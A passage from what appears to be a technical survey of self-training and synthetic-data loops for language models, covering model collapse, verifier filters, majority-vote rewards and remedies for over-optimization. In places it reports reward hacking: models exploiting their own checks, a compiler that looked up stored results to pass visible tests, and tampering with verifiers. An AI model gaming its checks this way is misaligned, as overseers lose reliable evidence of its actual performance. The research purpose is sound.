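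The damage is much smaller if each round adds its output to the existing data instead of replacing that data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites several papers on this, including one by Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), which found that errors then stay bounded. For example, suppose the first round estimates an average from n real measurements with variance σ², and each later round draws n synthetic ones with the same variance around the current estimate. If each new batch replaces the old data, every round adds σ²/n to the variance of the estimate, which reaches 10σ²/n after ten rounds. If the batches accumulate, round k's batch makes up 1/k of the data and adds only σ²/(nk²). The variance is then about 1.55σ²/n after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65σ²/n.

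A bound on the damage limits how much worse a model can get but doesn't show that the model improves. Real data do not always prevent harm either. Yi and colleagues cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) in which even a small share of synthetic data reduced performance.

Unfiltered self-training can help for a while. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) studies linear regression with more coefficients than training examples. The first model learns from noisy labels. In each later round, the current model labels new inputs and the next model fits those labels exactly, so it keeps only the part of the old model that the new inputs reveal. When there are twice as many coefficients as examples, each round removes about half of the squared error caused by the original noise, because that error points in random directions. The true signal fades more slowly because it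 lies along a direction in which the inputs vary a lot. If their variance there is 25 times as large as elsewhere, each round preserves 25/26 of the signal.

Self-training therefore removes noise faster than signal. With a signal of size 1 and a noise variance of 4, the formulas give a squared error of 4.07 for the first model, 1.09 after three rounds of self-training and 3.1 after ten. The error eventually approaches 25, the error of a model that always predicts zero. Improvement over a few rounds is weak evidence that a loop's filter works, since the model could improve just as much without one.

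### Generate, verify, keep and retrain

In each round of a filtered loop, the model writes several answers to each problem, and a verifier judges them. The program keeps the answers that pass or score highest, and fine-tuning on these answers produces the model for the next round. This method is often called rejection sampling. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a version in which a learned reward model ranks the answers and the program fine-tunes the starting model on the best ones. It also notes that there is little published guidance on how to choose the prompts or the reward model.

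The best-known early example for reasoning is STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner (Zelikman et al., 2022), which keeps worked solutions whose final answers are correct. Singh et al. (2023) developed the approach further in ReST-EM. "EM" stands for expectation–maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. In ReST-EM, the first step collects the model's successful answers, and the second trains the model on them.

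Song and colleagues write the effect of a filter as a reweighting. If r(x, y) is the probability that the filter accepts answer y to problem x, then the kept answers to that problem follow the distribution

q(y|x) = π(y|x) · r(x, y) / Σ π(y′|x) · r(x, y′),

where the sum runs over all answers y′. The filter can make an existing answer more common, but it cannot supply one that the model never gives.

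### An imperfect filter has a ceiling

Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, and that a filter passes 90 percent of them. Another 40 percent of the model's answers contain errors that the filter can usually detect, and 10 percent of these pass. The remaining 10 percent contain errors that the filter cannot detect, so they pass at the same rate as correct answers. Suppose also that each new model reproduces the mix of answers in its filtered training data.

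| Rounds of training | Correct | Errors mostly caught | Errors not detected | Answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 58% |
| 1 | 78% | 7% | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 1% | 17% | 89% |
| Limit | 83% | 0% | 17% | 90% |

Filtering raises accuracy by 33 percentage points here, but accuracy cannot exceed 5/6 because correct answers outnumber undetected errors by five to one at the start and the filter never changes that ratio. The pass rate is also only a proxy for accuracy. It rises from 58 to 89 percent in two rounds, while the share of undetected errors rises from 10 to 17 percent.

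Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer relative to a given kind of error by the ratio of their pass rates. If the undetected errors passed more often than correct answers, accuracy would rise and then fall, as in the earlier example with a starting accuracy of 60 percent. A second check that caught half of those errors at random would instead double the odds in every round and remove the ceiling on accuracy.

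### How accurate the verifier must be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derive a condition under which a verifier prevents collapse. In their model, a generator assigns one of two labels to each input and is wrong with probability p. The verifier keeps a share φ of the correct labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones, and a simple classifier then trains on what remains. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfect if p is below the breakdown point

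p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ),

and learns the exact opposite of the truth if p is above it. At the breakdown point, the kept data contain equal numbers of correct and wrong labels. Without a verifier, φ and ψ are equal and p* is 1/2, while for a perfect verifier ψ is 0 and p* is 1.

In the example above, φ is 0.9, and ψ averages 0.26 over the two kinds of error, which gives a breakdown point of 0.78. The initial error rate of 0.5 is well below that, but accuracy still stops rising at 83 percent. The results differ because the classifier in the theorem learns whichever label is more common, so the wrong labels cancel out. The model in the example copies its errors instead. Yi and colleagues criticize the theorem on similar grounds, arguing that it treats a generator's errors as random noise when they depend on the input.

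Feng and colleagues also tested the idea on a small transformer that calculates the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space). After training on 200,000 examples, the model got about 20 percent of its answers within 1 percent of the true values. New models trained on as many as 10 million of its unfiltered answers were less accurate. When a perfect verifier filtered the answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

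Weaker verifiers helped too. The new model overtook the original at a p* of about 0.65, which corresponds to a filter that keeps every good answer and about 54 percent of the bad ones. Feng and colleagues say this value is close to the generator's error rate, where the transition should occur according to their theorem. But a generator with 20 percent accuracy has an error rate of 80 percent, so the agreement is loose. In these experiments, p* was more useful for ranking filters than for predicting exactly when one would start to help.

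Over many rounds of retraining, a model can inherit its verifier's mistakes. Yi and colleagues study a verifier that accepts data close to its own estimate of the truth, which they call its "knowledge center". They prove that the retrained model converges to that estimate. Making the verifier stricter changes how fast the model converges but not where it ends up.

For instance, suppose that the true value is 10, but a verifier estimates it as 11 and accepts anything between 8 and 14. The first model generates numbers with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2. The accepted numbers average 9.3, which becomes the next model's mean. If every round has plenty of data, the following models have means of 10.1, 10.5 and 10.7, and the sequence approaches 11. The error falls from 3 to 0.1 in two rounds, so a designer who stopped there would consider the verifier excellent, but with more rounds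 the error climbs toward 1.

In simulations, an image generator and a small language model trained to summarize news, Yi and colleagues report the expected pattern of early gains followed by a plateau or decline. The image generator started with 500 real pictures of handwritten digits and produced sharp digits after 40 rounds of training on filtered data, while the unfiltered version degraded badly. Their proof applies only to linear regression with a fixed set of input directions.

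Even a verifier with access to the true values can be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a regression model in which the verifier accepts an answer if it is within δ of the true value. The generator adds random noise to its answers, much as a higher sampling temperature does. With very little noise, the accepted answers are mostly ones the generator already got right, so it has little to learn from them. More noise sometimes corrects the generator's mistakes by chance, and the verifier accepts those corrections. Too much noise increases the error again.

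When noise dominates the model's initial error and the program retrains all the weights, the squared error inherited from the first model shrinks roughly as the fourth power of δ. Halving δ divides this error by about 16 but only halves the number of accepted answers. If the program retrains only some weights, as developers often do to save memory, errors in the frozen weights limit this benefit. A very small δ then leaves too few examples to estimate the retrained weights well, and the total error rises.

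### Choosing what to check answers against

The filter that takes the least compute relies on agreement among the model's answers or on the probabilities it assigns them. A filter that keeps majority answers accepts any mistake the model makes often enough, just as a majority-vote reward does. Filtering by probability has had mixed results. In Feng and colleagues' tests on eigenvalue problems, at least one of the 50 most promising candidate answers was within 1 percent of the truth 60 percent of the time. The candidate to which the model gave the highest probability was that close only 19 percent of the time.

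In a second task, a model's own probabilities did work as a filter. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model, on an eighth of a set of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries. The model then summarized all the articles, and the researchers kept the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability. A new model trained on these did better than the original. The filter could select among articles as well as summaries, including many articles that the original model had not trained on. Feng and colleagues think it also favoured examples that were easy to learn.

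Surprisingly, using the stronger Llama-3 as the filter was about as good as choosing summaries at random, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries itself. A model's skill at a task is therefore a poor guide to its value as a verifier. It is safer to measure φ and ψ on a small sample with known answers before training. (V here was the share of words in common with a professional summary, which is itself only a proxy for quality.)

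A learned reward model can rank answers to tasks that have no single correct answer, such as writing an essay. Keeping only the top-scoring answers selects those the reward model overrated by chance as well as those that are good, and the reward model's biases affect every round. According to Yi and colleagues, Ferbach and colleagues (2024) proved that repeated filtering by a fixed reward moves a model towards the outputs with the highest reward and eventually eliminates variety in what it produces. Strict filtering makes this happen faster.

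Running a program gives more direct evidence, but the result depends on the tests. TeSearch, a method by Cheng and colleagues (2026) that Pu and colleagues describe, searches for compact test suites. When applied to revisions of a small coding agent, its suites rejected 59.9 percent of the revisions that changed the agent's behaviour and 4 percent of those that did not. The project's existing tests rejected only 25.3 percent of the revisions that changed behaviour. If every change in behaviour is an error, filtering with the new suites would multiply the odds that an accepted revision is good by 2.4, compared with at most 1.3 for the old tests. Later rounds would not repeat that gain, because an error that the tests miss once will normally pass them again.

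Formal proofs allow the strictest filter. A sound proof checker accepts no invalid proof, so ψ is zero when the filter judges only whether a proof establishes its formal statement. Trinh and colleagues (2024), cited by Feng and colleagues, used a symbolic deduction engine to verify solutions to Olympiad geometry problems. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the intended problem, in which case a model could learn from valid proofs of the wrong theorem.

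People can notice such a mismatch, and their standards do not automatically change when the model does. But Song and colleagues point out that coding tools already write programs faster than people can review them. Reviewers could still check a sample of the accepted answers to estimate how many errors the automatic filter misses, which the pass rate does not measure.

### Code models that got worse under every filter

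Song and colleagues tested several filters over five rounds of training a model on code it had written. In each round, the model wrote programs in response to a fixed set of prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on 5,000 of those programs. One filter accepted programs that compiled, and another rejected programs that were short or repetitive. Two others used the model's own scores. One kept the quarter of programs that were most predictable to the model, and the other kept the quarter that the model scored most strongly as "good" over "bad".

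The table gives the percentage of problems solved with a single attempt on the HumanEval+ and MBPP+ benchmarks, in that order. For each type of filter, it includes the one with the best final HumanEval+ score.

| Model | Before training | No filter | Outside filter | Model's own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1B | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
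| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

Every model lost at least two-fifths of its initial score on both benchmarks. Filtering by the models' own scores gave the best final HumanEval+ result for three of the four models, and two models did best on MBPP+ with no filter. These results do not establish Song and colleagues' conclusion that stable training needs outside verification.

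The outside filters also never checked whether a program solved its problem. In the last round with Qwen2.5-Coder, the compilation filter raised the share of runnable training programs from 33 to 90 percent, but the model's HumanEval+ score ended 27 points below where it started. A program can run without solving its problem, so the filter mostly selected for a property the researchers did not want for its own sake.

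As mentioned earlier, ratings also rose under self-scoring while the code got worse. Song and colleagues call this a "rubber-stamp" regime and prove that a filter equally likely to accept every program has no effect on the training data, which follows directly from the reweighting formula. Their rating filter always kept the top-rated quarter of programs, so higher ratings could not let more through. That filter would fail when the order of the ratings was no longer related to correctness.

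The differences between filters may partly be chance. When the researchers randomly reversed 5 percent of one outside filter's decisions, the model kept 4 percent of its starting HumanEval score after five rounds, compared with 23 percent with the intact filter. When they reversed 20 percent, it kept 26 percent. They interpret this as sensitivity to the filter's calibration. A simpler explanation is that single runs vary a lot, in which case most comparisons in the table are unreliable. Such variation is much less likely to explain the decline itself, because it happened in all four models.

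Adding real data didn't stop the decline either. In one comparison, the final score was 36 percent of the starting score without a filter, 25 percent with a filter that required programs to run, and 18 percent when 250 fresh, verified examples replaced 5 percent of the filtered data. This doesn't contradict the work on accumulating data, which keeps all the original examples instead of adding a few new ones, but it does show that a small amount of real data won't necessarily make a loop safe.

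### Hard problems and unusual solutions

Filtering can remove the examples a model could learn the most from. Suppose half the problems in a training set are easy, and the model solves them 90 percent of the time, while the other half are hard, and it solves them 5 percent of the time. With four attempts at each, an easy problem contributes an average of 3.6 correct solutions and a hard one 0.2, so about 95 percent of the filtered data comes from easy problems. About four-fifths of the hard problems contribute nothing. Even a perfect verifier has this effect, because it can only accept solutions that the model finds.

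Lucky guesses make the imbalance worse. If the problems are multiple-choice with four options and the model guesses whenever it cannot find a solution, a filter that checks only the final answer accepts 29 percent of its attempts at the hard problems. About five in six of the accepted attempts are guesses with made-up reasoning, compared with about one in 37 for the easy problems. In both cases, all the final answers in the training data are correct.

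Designers can limit the number of solutions they keep for each problem and spend more attempts on the hard ones. With 32 attempts, the model would solve a problem from the hard group at least once about 81 percent of the time. *HS-STaR* (2025), a variant of STaR, estimates the difficulty of each problem and then makes extra attempts at those near the limit of the model's ability. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, targeting these problems worked better than targeting any other combination of difficulty levels. The choice of problems matters. Extra attempts at problems the method classed as "inliers" led to a score of 44.2 after three rounds, compared with 45.7 for no extra attempts.

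The variety of solutions to a single problem can also shrink. If a model usually solves a problem by algebra and occasionally by geometry, most of the kept solutions will use algebra, and a small sample may contain no geometry at all. Pu and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues (2024) in which accuracy on a single attempt rose while the diversity of answers and performance on other tasks declined. Later rounds can then achieve less, because the filter has fewer kinds of solution to choose from. Removing near-duplicates before training would help preserve the rarer method, though it cannot restore one the model has stopped using.

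### How many examples to keep in each round

Song and colleagues kept 5,000 programs in every round. *Spend Wisely* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) argues that such constant budgets are a mistake and that later rounds need more data.

In a simple example, a model generates numbers from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance σ². The reward is highest at 0, and the filter is more likely to keep numbers closer to 0. With one choice of reward, the kept numbers have mean θ/2, so each round halves the model's distance from 0. But estimating the new mean from n kept numbers adds a random error with variance σ²/(2n). If n stays the same, the variance of the accumulated error settles at 2σ²/(3n). Later rounds also halve the errors from earlier ones, so precision matters most in the last rounds. In this case, the best policy is to double n every round.

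A more general theorem covers models that learn by gradient descent. If n is constant, the final reward has at least a one-in-four chance of falling short of the best possible value by an amount proportional to 1/√n or more. If n grows quickly enough, the reward can get arbitrarily close to the best value.

Yang and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama-3-8B, using mathematics problems in a standard version and two harder ones. As in STaR, the filter kept solutions with the correct final answer. The table shows the percentage of new problems the model solved. For the constant and linear schedules, it uses the highest-budget version.

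| Examples kept per round | Standard | Harder | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55.6 | 35.0 | 15.7 |
| 25,600 every time | 64.0 | 41.7 | 18.8 |
| Growing steadily, by 7,680 a round | 64.2 | 40.8 | 19.2 |
| Doubling, starting from 2,560 | 65.7 | 47.3 | 20.7 |

All three schedules improved the model on every set of problems, unlike the filters in the code experiments. Checking answers for correctness may explain the difference, but the models, tasks and training procedures also differed. Doubling did best, though its lead was small except on the middle set. Yang and colleagues also picked that schedule from several they had tried, which may have given it a slight advantage.

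In a second experiment, the researchers trained an image model to remove noise from pictures of handwritten digits. Constant budgets did as well as growing ones at first, but their performance then levelled off and eventually fell. The researchers attribute this to overfitting. The theorem explains why a constant budget would stop short of the best result, but not why performance would fall. A mismatch between U and V cannot explain the decline either, because the filter compared each picture with the true clean image, using the same measure they used to judge the final model.

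## Early stopping, held-out tests and outside verifiers

Besides filtering the training data, designers can limit how far the loop optimizes its score, change the reward, or take the score from outside the model. Several of these remedies have prevented policy collapse for the length of an experiment, but the most dependable ones need some trusted answers.

### Stopping before accuracy falls

The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy peaks. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 percent of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems with known answers, and tracked accuracy on them during majority-vote training. Accuracy on every other test peaked at nearly the same step, so stopping when accuracy peaked on the held-out problems gave close to the best accuracy on the other tests too.

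Early stopping cannot improve on the loop's peak accuracy, because it uses the labels only to decide when to stop and does not correct wrong majority answers. Designers also need other labelled problems to measure final accuracy, because the loop uses the 174 problems to choose a stopping point.

Training on easier problems can delay the fall in accuracy. Shafayat and colleagues trained for three passes on the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems, which takes about as many steps as one pass through the full set. Accuracy began to fall after 400 to 600 steps on the full set but did not fall on the easy third, where it ended close to the accuracy from training on all of DAPO with correct answers. The result was similar whether they picked problems by the untrained model's accuracy, which requires labels, or by the share of its answers that matched the most common one, which does not.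 A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also stayed stable on these problems.

The average reward on the easy problems quickly rose to about 0.9, which left little disagreement for training to act on. Ding's theory also predicts that problems with confident initial answers change less under updates shared across problems. The smaller number of problems is a less likely explanation, since He and colleagues saw accuracy fall with as few as 512 problems. A run on a random third of DAPO would settle the question. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that longer training could still cause a collapse. Choosing problems by majority size also keeps those on which the model is confidently wrong.

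### A stopping rule with a guarantee

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule that requires only an upper bound on how much the proxy and the true reward can differ, and uses no correct answers during training.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with less weight given to later steps. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. A fixed reward assigns a value to each action in each situation, so a policy's expected reward is the sum of its frequencies weighted by these values. The proxy and the true reward correspond to two directions in this space, and the angle θ between them measures how much they differ.

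At first, optimization moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if θ is less than 90 degrees. But no frequency can be negative, so the policy eventually reaches a boundary and has to move along it. The policy then gains less proxy reward for the same distance, and the true reward may fall.

Suppose the policy is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. In the worst case, the true reward's direction is a further θ away, and the true reward falls once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. The proxy gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ, so the rule is to stop when

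(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · ‖R₁‖,

where ‖R₁‖ is the gain per unit of distance when the policy moves straight in the proxy's direction. If θ could be as large as 30 degrees, training stops when gains are half as fast as at the start. If θ is at most 10 degrees, it continues until they are about 17 percent as fast.

If the designers' assumed limit on the angle θ is correct, the rule stops training before the true reward can fall. If the gain per unit of distance also never increases during training, the rule picks the policy with the best worst-case true reward among those training passes through. If the gain does increase at some point, the rule may stop training too early, but it still prevents the fall. If θ is larger than the assumed limit, the outcome can be as bad as without the rule.

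Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent crosses to reach a goal. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it reduced the reward by between 10 and 44 percent on average, depending on the environment. The loss is large because the rule stops optimization as soon as any true reward within the angle could start to fall, even though most would have kept rising. They therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

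The early-stopping guarantee does not extend to majority-vote training. The votes change as the model changes, so the reward has no fixed direction or angle to the true reward. Even with a fixed reward model, applying the guarantee would require estimating how often the model produces each of an enormous number of partly written texts.

### KL penalties and quantilization

A KL penalty can fail completely when the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, and in majority-vote training it has mostly delayed collapse. A stronger penalty helps only if collapse moves the model sufficiently further from the original than useful learning does. Suppose useful learning raises the average reward by 0.2 at a KL divergence of 20, and collapse raises it by 0.5 at a divergence of 100. Useful learning then has the highest penalised reward when the penalty coefficient β is between about 0.004 and 0.01. If collapse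 needs a divergence of only 40, no value of β achieves this, because a weak penalty favours collapse and one strong enough to rule it out favours the original model.

Quantilization limits optimization by picking at random from the top-scoring share q of the original model's outputs instead of taking the best one, so no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Suppose one output in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the scorer and gets the highest score. Choosing the best of 1,000 outputs selects an exploit 63 percent of the time, while choosing at random from the top tenth does so 1 percent of the time. The drawback is lower quality when the scorer is sound. In the earlier example with normally distributed values and errors, the expected true value is 1.24 for a random choice from the top tenth and 1.77 for the best of 100.

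Repeated rounds weaken this protection. The loop in the earlier example, which keeps the top half of its outputs, quantilizes with q = 1/2 in each round. After ten rounds, an output can be 1,024 times as likely as it was originally, which is enough for the exploit to take over completely. To keep the original limit, every round would have to choose from the first model's outputs, and the system would lose the benefit of building on earlier rounds.

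### Rewarding agreement between different sources

Some methods keep the majority vote but try to make its errors less likely to reinforce themselves. One, which He and colleagues list as Co-Reward, also asks a rephrased version of each question. An answer earns one point for matching the majority on the original wording and another for matching the majority on the new wording. This can expose mistakes that depend on the wording, but not those the model makes either way. A model that answers 1 to every question still earns full marks.

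In *Co-RL*, Yang and colleagues train two models together and reward each for matching the other's majority answer. The models share no weights, so neither sets its own target. The full version of the method also gives one model rephrased questions. The researchers trained pairs of models from different families on mathematics problems, then tested them on mathematics, programming and science. The table shows average scores, in percent, on seven benchmarks.

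| Model | Before training | Own majority vote | Ground-truth reward | Co-RL, with rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 47.4 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 57.9 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.1 | 47.7 |

Co-RL had the best average for all four models, though its lead over the ground-truth reward was small. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ground-truth reward did better on all three mathematics benchmarks. Most of Co-RL's gain for Qwen2.5-7B came from the second model, since the average was already 58.2 without rephrasing.

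The difference in stability was much larger. At the end of a long run, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each scored about 22 points higher on a 500-problem mathematics test after training with Co-RL than after training on their own majority votes. On the same test, the gaps in the scores behind the table are only 2 and 5 points, so those majority-vote scores probably come from before the collapse. Early stopping might therefore provide much of Co-RL's benefit while training one model instead of two.

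Yang and colleagues also analyse a simplified case in which every answer is either right or wrong. A model that trains on its own votes ends up right if its initial probability of a right answer is above one half. With Co-RL, both models end up right if their initial probabilities add up to more than 1. If one model starts at 0.9 and the other at 0.2, the better one corrects the worse one. If they start at 0.6 and 0.3, both end up wrong, although the better model would have ended up right alone. If the starting probabilities were spread evenly over all combinations, each model would end up right on half of the problems under either method. Co-RL's advantage therefore depends on the right model usually being the more confident one when the two disagree.

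The method also depends on the two models making different mistakes. Before training, exactly one model was right on 29 to 31 percent of problems for pairs from different families, and on 19 to 25 percent for pairs of identical models. Pairs that still disagreed more at the end of training also gained more over ordinary majority voting. But if both models learned to answer 1 to every problem, each would give the other the full reward.

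### Rewarding the path to an answer

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, by Zhang and colleagues, introduces CoVo, a method that rewards the steps leading to an answer. At each step of a solution, CoVo measures the probability the model assigns to each of the final answers it has given to that problem. A solution's consistency is the share of steps at which its own final answer is the most probable. Its volatility is the position of the last step at which another answer is more probable, as a fraction of the solution's length. Correct solutions tend to have high consistency and low volatility, so CoVo rewards that combination. It adds a bonus for less predictable steps to keep the solutions varied.

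On 500 mathematics problems, CoVo scored only slightly higher than majority voting. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2 percent with CoVo and 67.8 percent with majority voting, a difference of two problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.2 and 51.0 percent, a difference of one. These are final scores, so they do not show whether CoVo delays collapse. CoVo also may not stop a model from answering 0 to every problem. A model that favoured 0 from the first step would have perfect consistency and no volatility, so only the bonus for less predictable steps could discourage it.

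### Protecting answers that are losing the vote

Training can make the right answer so unlikely that it receives no votes. If the answer's probability falls to 1 percent, a sample of 32 solutions misses it 72 percent of the time, and then even a ground-truth reward has no correct solution to reinforce. A safeguard would have to act before a competing answer reaches 95 percent, because Hwang and colleagues saw no answer recover after that point.

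Without labels, a program cannot check whether an answer that is losing votes is right. It could record the initial votes and stop training on a problem when any answer that started with at least, say, 20 percent of the votes falls below 5 percent. This would preserve some right answers, but it would also interrupt useful training when the answer losing votes was wrong. Shafayat and colleagues' fixed list of initial majority answers is simpler, but it protects only right answers that won the first vote.

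A bonus for varied answers does not solve this either. In Ding's theory, a bonus weight of at most one half is enough to stop the model from drifting to the same answer for every problem. But in the small Transformer described earlier, the instability moved to another shared pattern and the bonus did not preserve accuracy. A model could, for example, answer according to whether the first digit is odd, which would make its answers evenly spread and perfectly consistent but unrelated to the task.

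### Letting the model check its own arithmetic

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. He and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others. After the model wrote an expression, they prompted it again to judge whether the expression was correct, and they used its verdict as the reward.

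For both models, this self-verification led to higher accuracy than the trajectory-level entropy reward, which rewards confidence. Reward accuracy, the share of verdicts that were right, fell at about step 200, a drop that He and colleagues attribute to the model exploiting its own checks. Reward accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50 percent, while the share of correct expressions kept rising.

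A reward accuracy above 50 percent is weak evidence of good checking, because a checker that accepts everything is right 60 percent of the time if 60 percent of the expressions are correct. The recovery could therefore come partly from better expressions rather than better verdicts. But if the checker accepted everything, every expression would get the same reward and the model would learn nothing, so the continued improvement suggests that the verdicts were informative.

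A short program can check an expression using only the numbers and target in the puzzle, so the experiment did not need a list of solutions. The program supplied the ground-truth reward for comparison and measured the accuracy of the model's verdicts. It is not entirely clear from He and colleagues' description whether the program also influenced the self-verification reward. It cannot have been the only source of that reward, because the reward would then have been 100 percent accurate.

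He et al. call self-verification an external reward because it relies on the ease of checking. Under the definition used here, it is still intrinsic because the model produces the verdict. Self-verification also depends on the model's ability to follow instructions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two checking prompts, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both and rose from over 60 percent to over 80 percent.

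A separate program would be a better checker where one exists. He and colleagues mention LADDER, a method for learning integration that checks a proposed answer numerically at sampled points. They argue that such verifiers remain reliable as the model improves, because a compiler or proof checker returns the same result for the same input, whoever wrote it. That is true of any given output, but training changes which outputs the verifier receives. The C compiler that looked up stored results passed nearly all its visible tests without any change to those tests. An outside verifier removes the feedback between a model and its own verdicts, but its checks can still be incomplete.

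### Noticing that the score and the goal have separated

In Shafayat and colleagues' runs, the reward and the KL divergence both rose suddenly as accuracy fell. A program can monitor the reward and the KL divergence without labels. But a jump is not a reliable sign of failure on its own, because accuracy declined gradually in He and colleagues' majority-vote runs, and the reward also rises in successful training.

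Entropy is harder to interpret because the earlier experiments found both falling and very high entropy, so an alarm should respond to large changes in either direction. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, rewarding confidence led to excessively long answers and shrinking differences between rewards.

When no labels are available, the clearest sign of failure is a model giving the same answer to different problems. A program can measure how often the most common final answer appears across a batch of unrelated problems. If that share rises from 3 to 30 percent, the model is probably ignoring the problems. This check would miss a model that alternates between several arbitrary answers, as Ding's network learned to do.

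A widening gap between the training score and accuracy on a held-out test is the most direct evidence of over-optimization. If two versions of a model differ on 20 percent of 500 test problems, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 2 points, so a drop of 4 points would be a reasonable threshold for an alarm. But over 20 independent checks, chance alone would trigger at least one alarm about 37 percent of the time, so a second set of problems should confirm the drop before anyone discards a run.

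Designers can also test the scorer. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, propose evaluating the feedback's accuracy separately from the model's ability. People could label a small sample of outputs from each round and count the scorer's mistakes. This can reveal a problem before the model's accuracy falls, but it can also raise a false alarm, as in the Countdown experiment, where reward accuracy dipped while the model continued to improve.

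### The Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues use collapse to choose which model to train. They run the test with harsh settings described earlier and record the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1 percent, which they call the Model Collapse Step. This step predicted the gains from later training with correct answers better than a common alternative based on how many problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts.

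The test runs for all seven models needed about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for training them with correct answers. The evidence is limited because three models collapsed by step 22 and the other four lasted at least 112 steps, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups.

He and colleagues say the method needs no correct answers, which is true of the training reward, but measuring reward accuracy requires them. The step also comes too late to serve as an alarm during ordinary training, because stopping once reward accuracy is below 1 percent would save almost nothing.

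### Checking again with a larger budget

Some losses, such as those in the ten-task example, don't show up at the loop's usual budget. A designer could rerun every tenth accepted version with ten times that budget, which would roughly double the resources needed to evaluate accepted versions. The designer could also use the larger budget for more test cases or human review.

These checks should compare the latest version with the original as well as with its predecessor. If a test can detect only drops of 4 points or more, ten successive drops of 2 points would each go unnoticed but add up to 20. Keeping the earlier versions lets designers return to one from before the decline.

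The table lists the form of Goodhart's law that each remedy mainly addresses. Because the forms overlap, some remedies also help with others.

| Remedy | Main form | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking scores, or retesting winners on new questions | Regressional | Errors that the scorer repeats on every set of questions |
| Early stopping with labelled problems | Extremal | Wrong majorities at the peak, and failures that the labelled problems do not reveal |
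| KL penalty or quantilization | Extremal | Bad outputs close to the original model, and movement that builds up if each round starts from the last |
| Easier problems, or a fixed list of answers | Extremal | Wrong answers that the model favoured from the start |
| Rephrased questions, or votes from a second model | Extremal | Mistakes common to both wordings or both models |
| Rewards for consistent reasoning paths | Extremal | Wrong answers that the model favours from the first step |
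| Correcting for length, or scoring outcomes | Causal | Other features that raise the score, and effects that the outcome does not measure |
| Re-evaluation with a larger budget | Causal | Harm between checks, and failures that appear only beyond the larger budget |
| Hidden tests or an outside verifier | Adversarial | Requirements that nobody tests, and tampering with the verifier |
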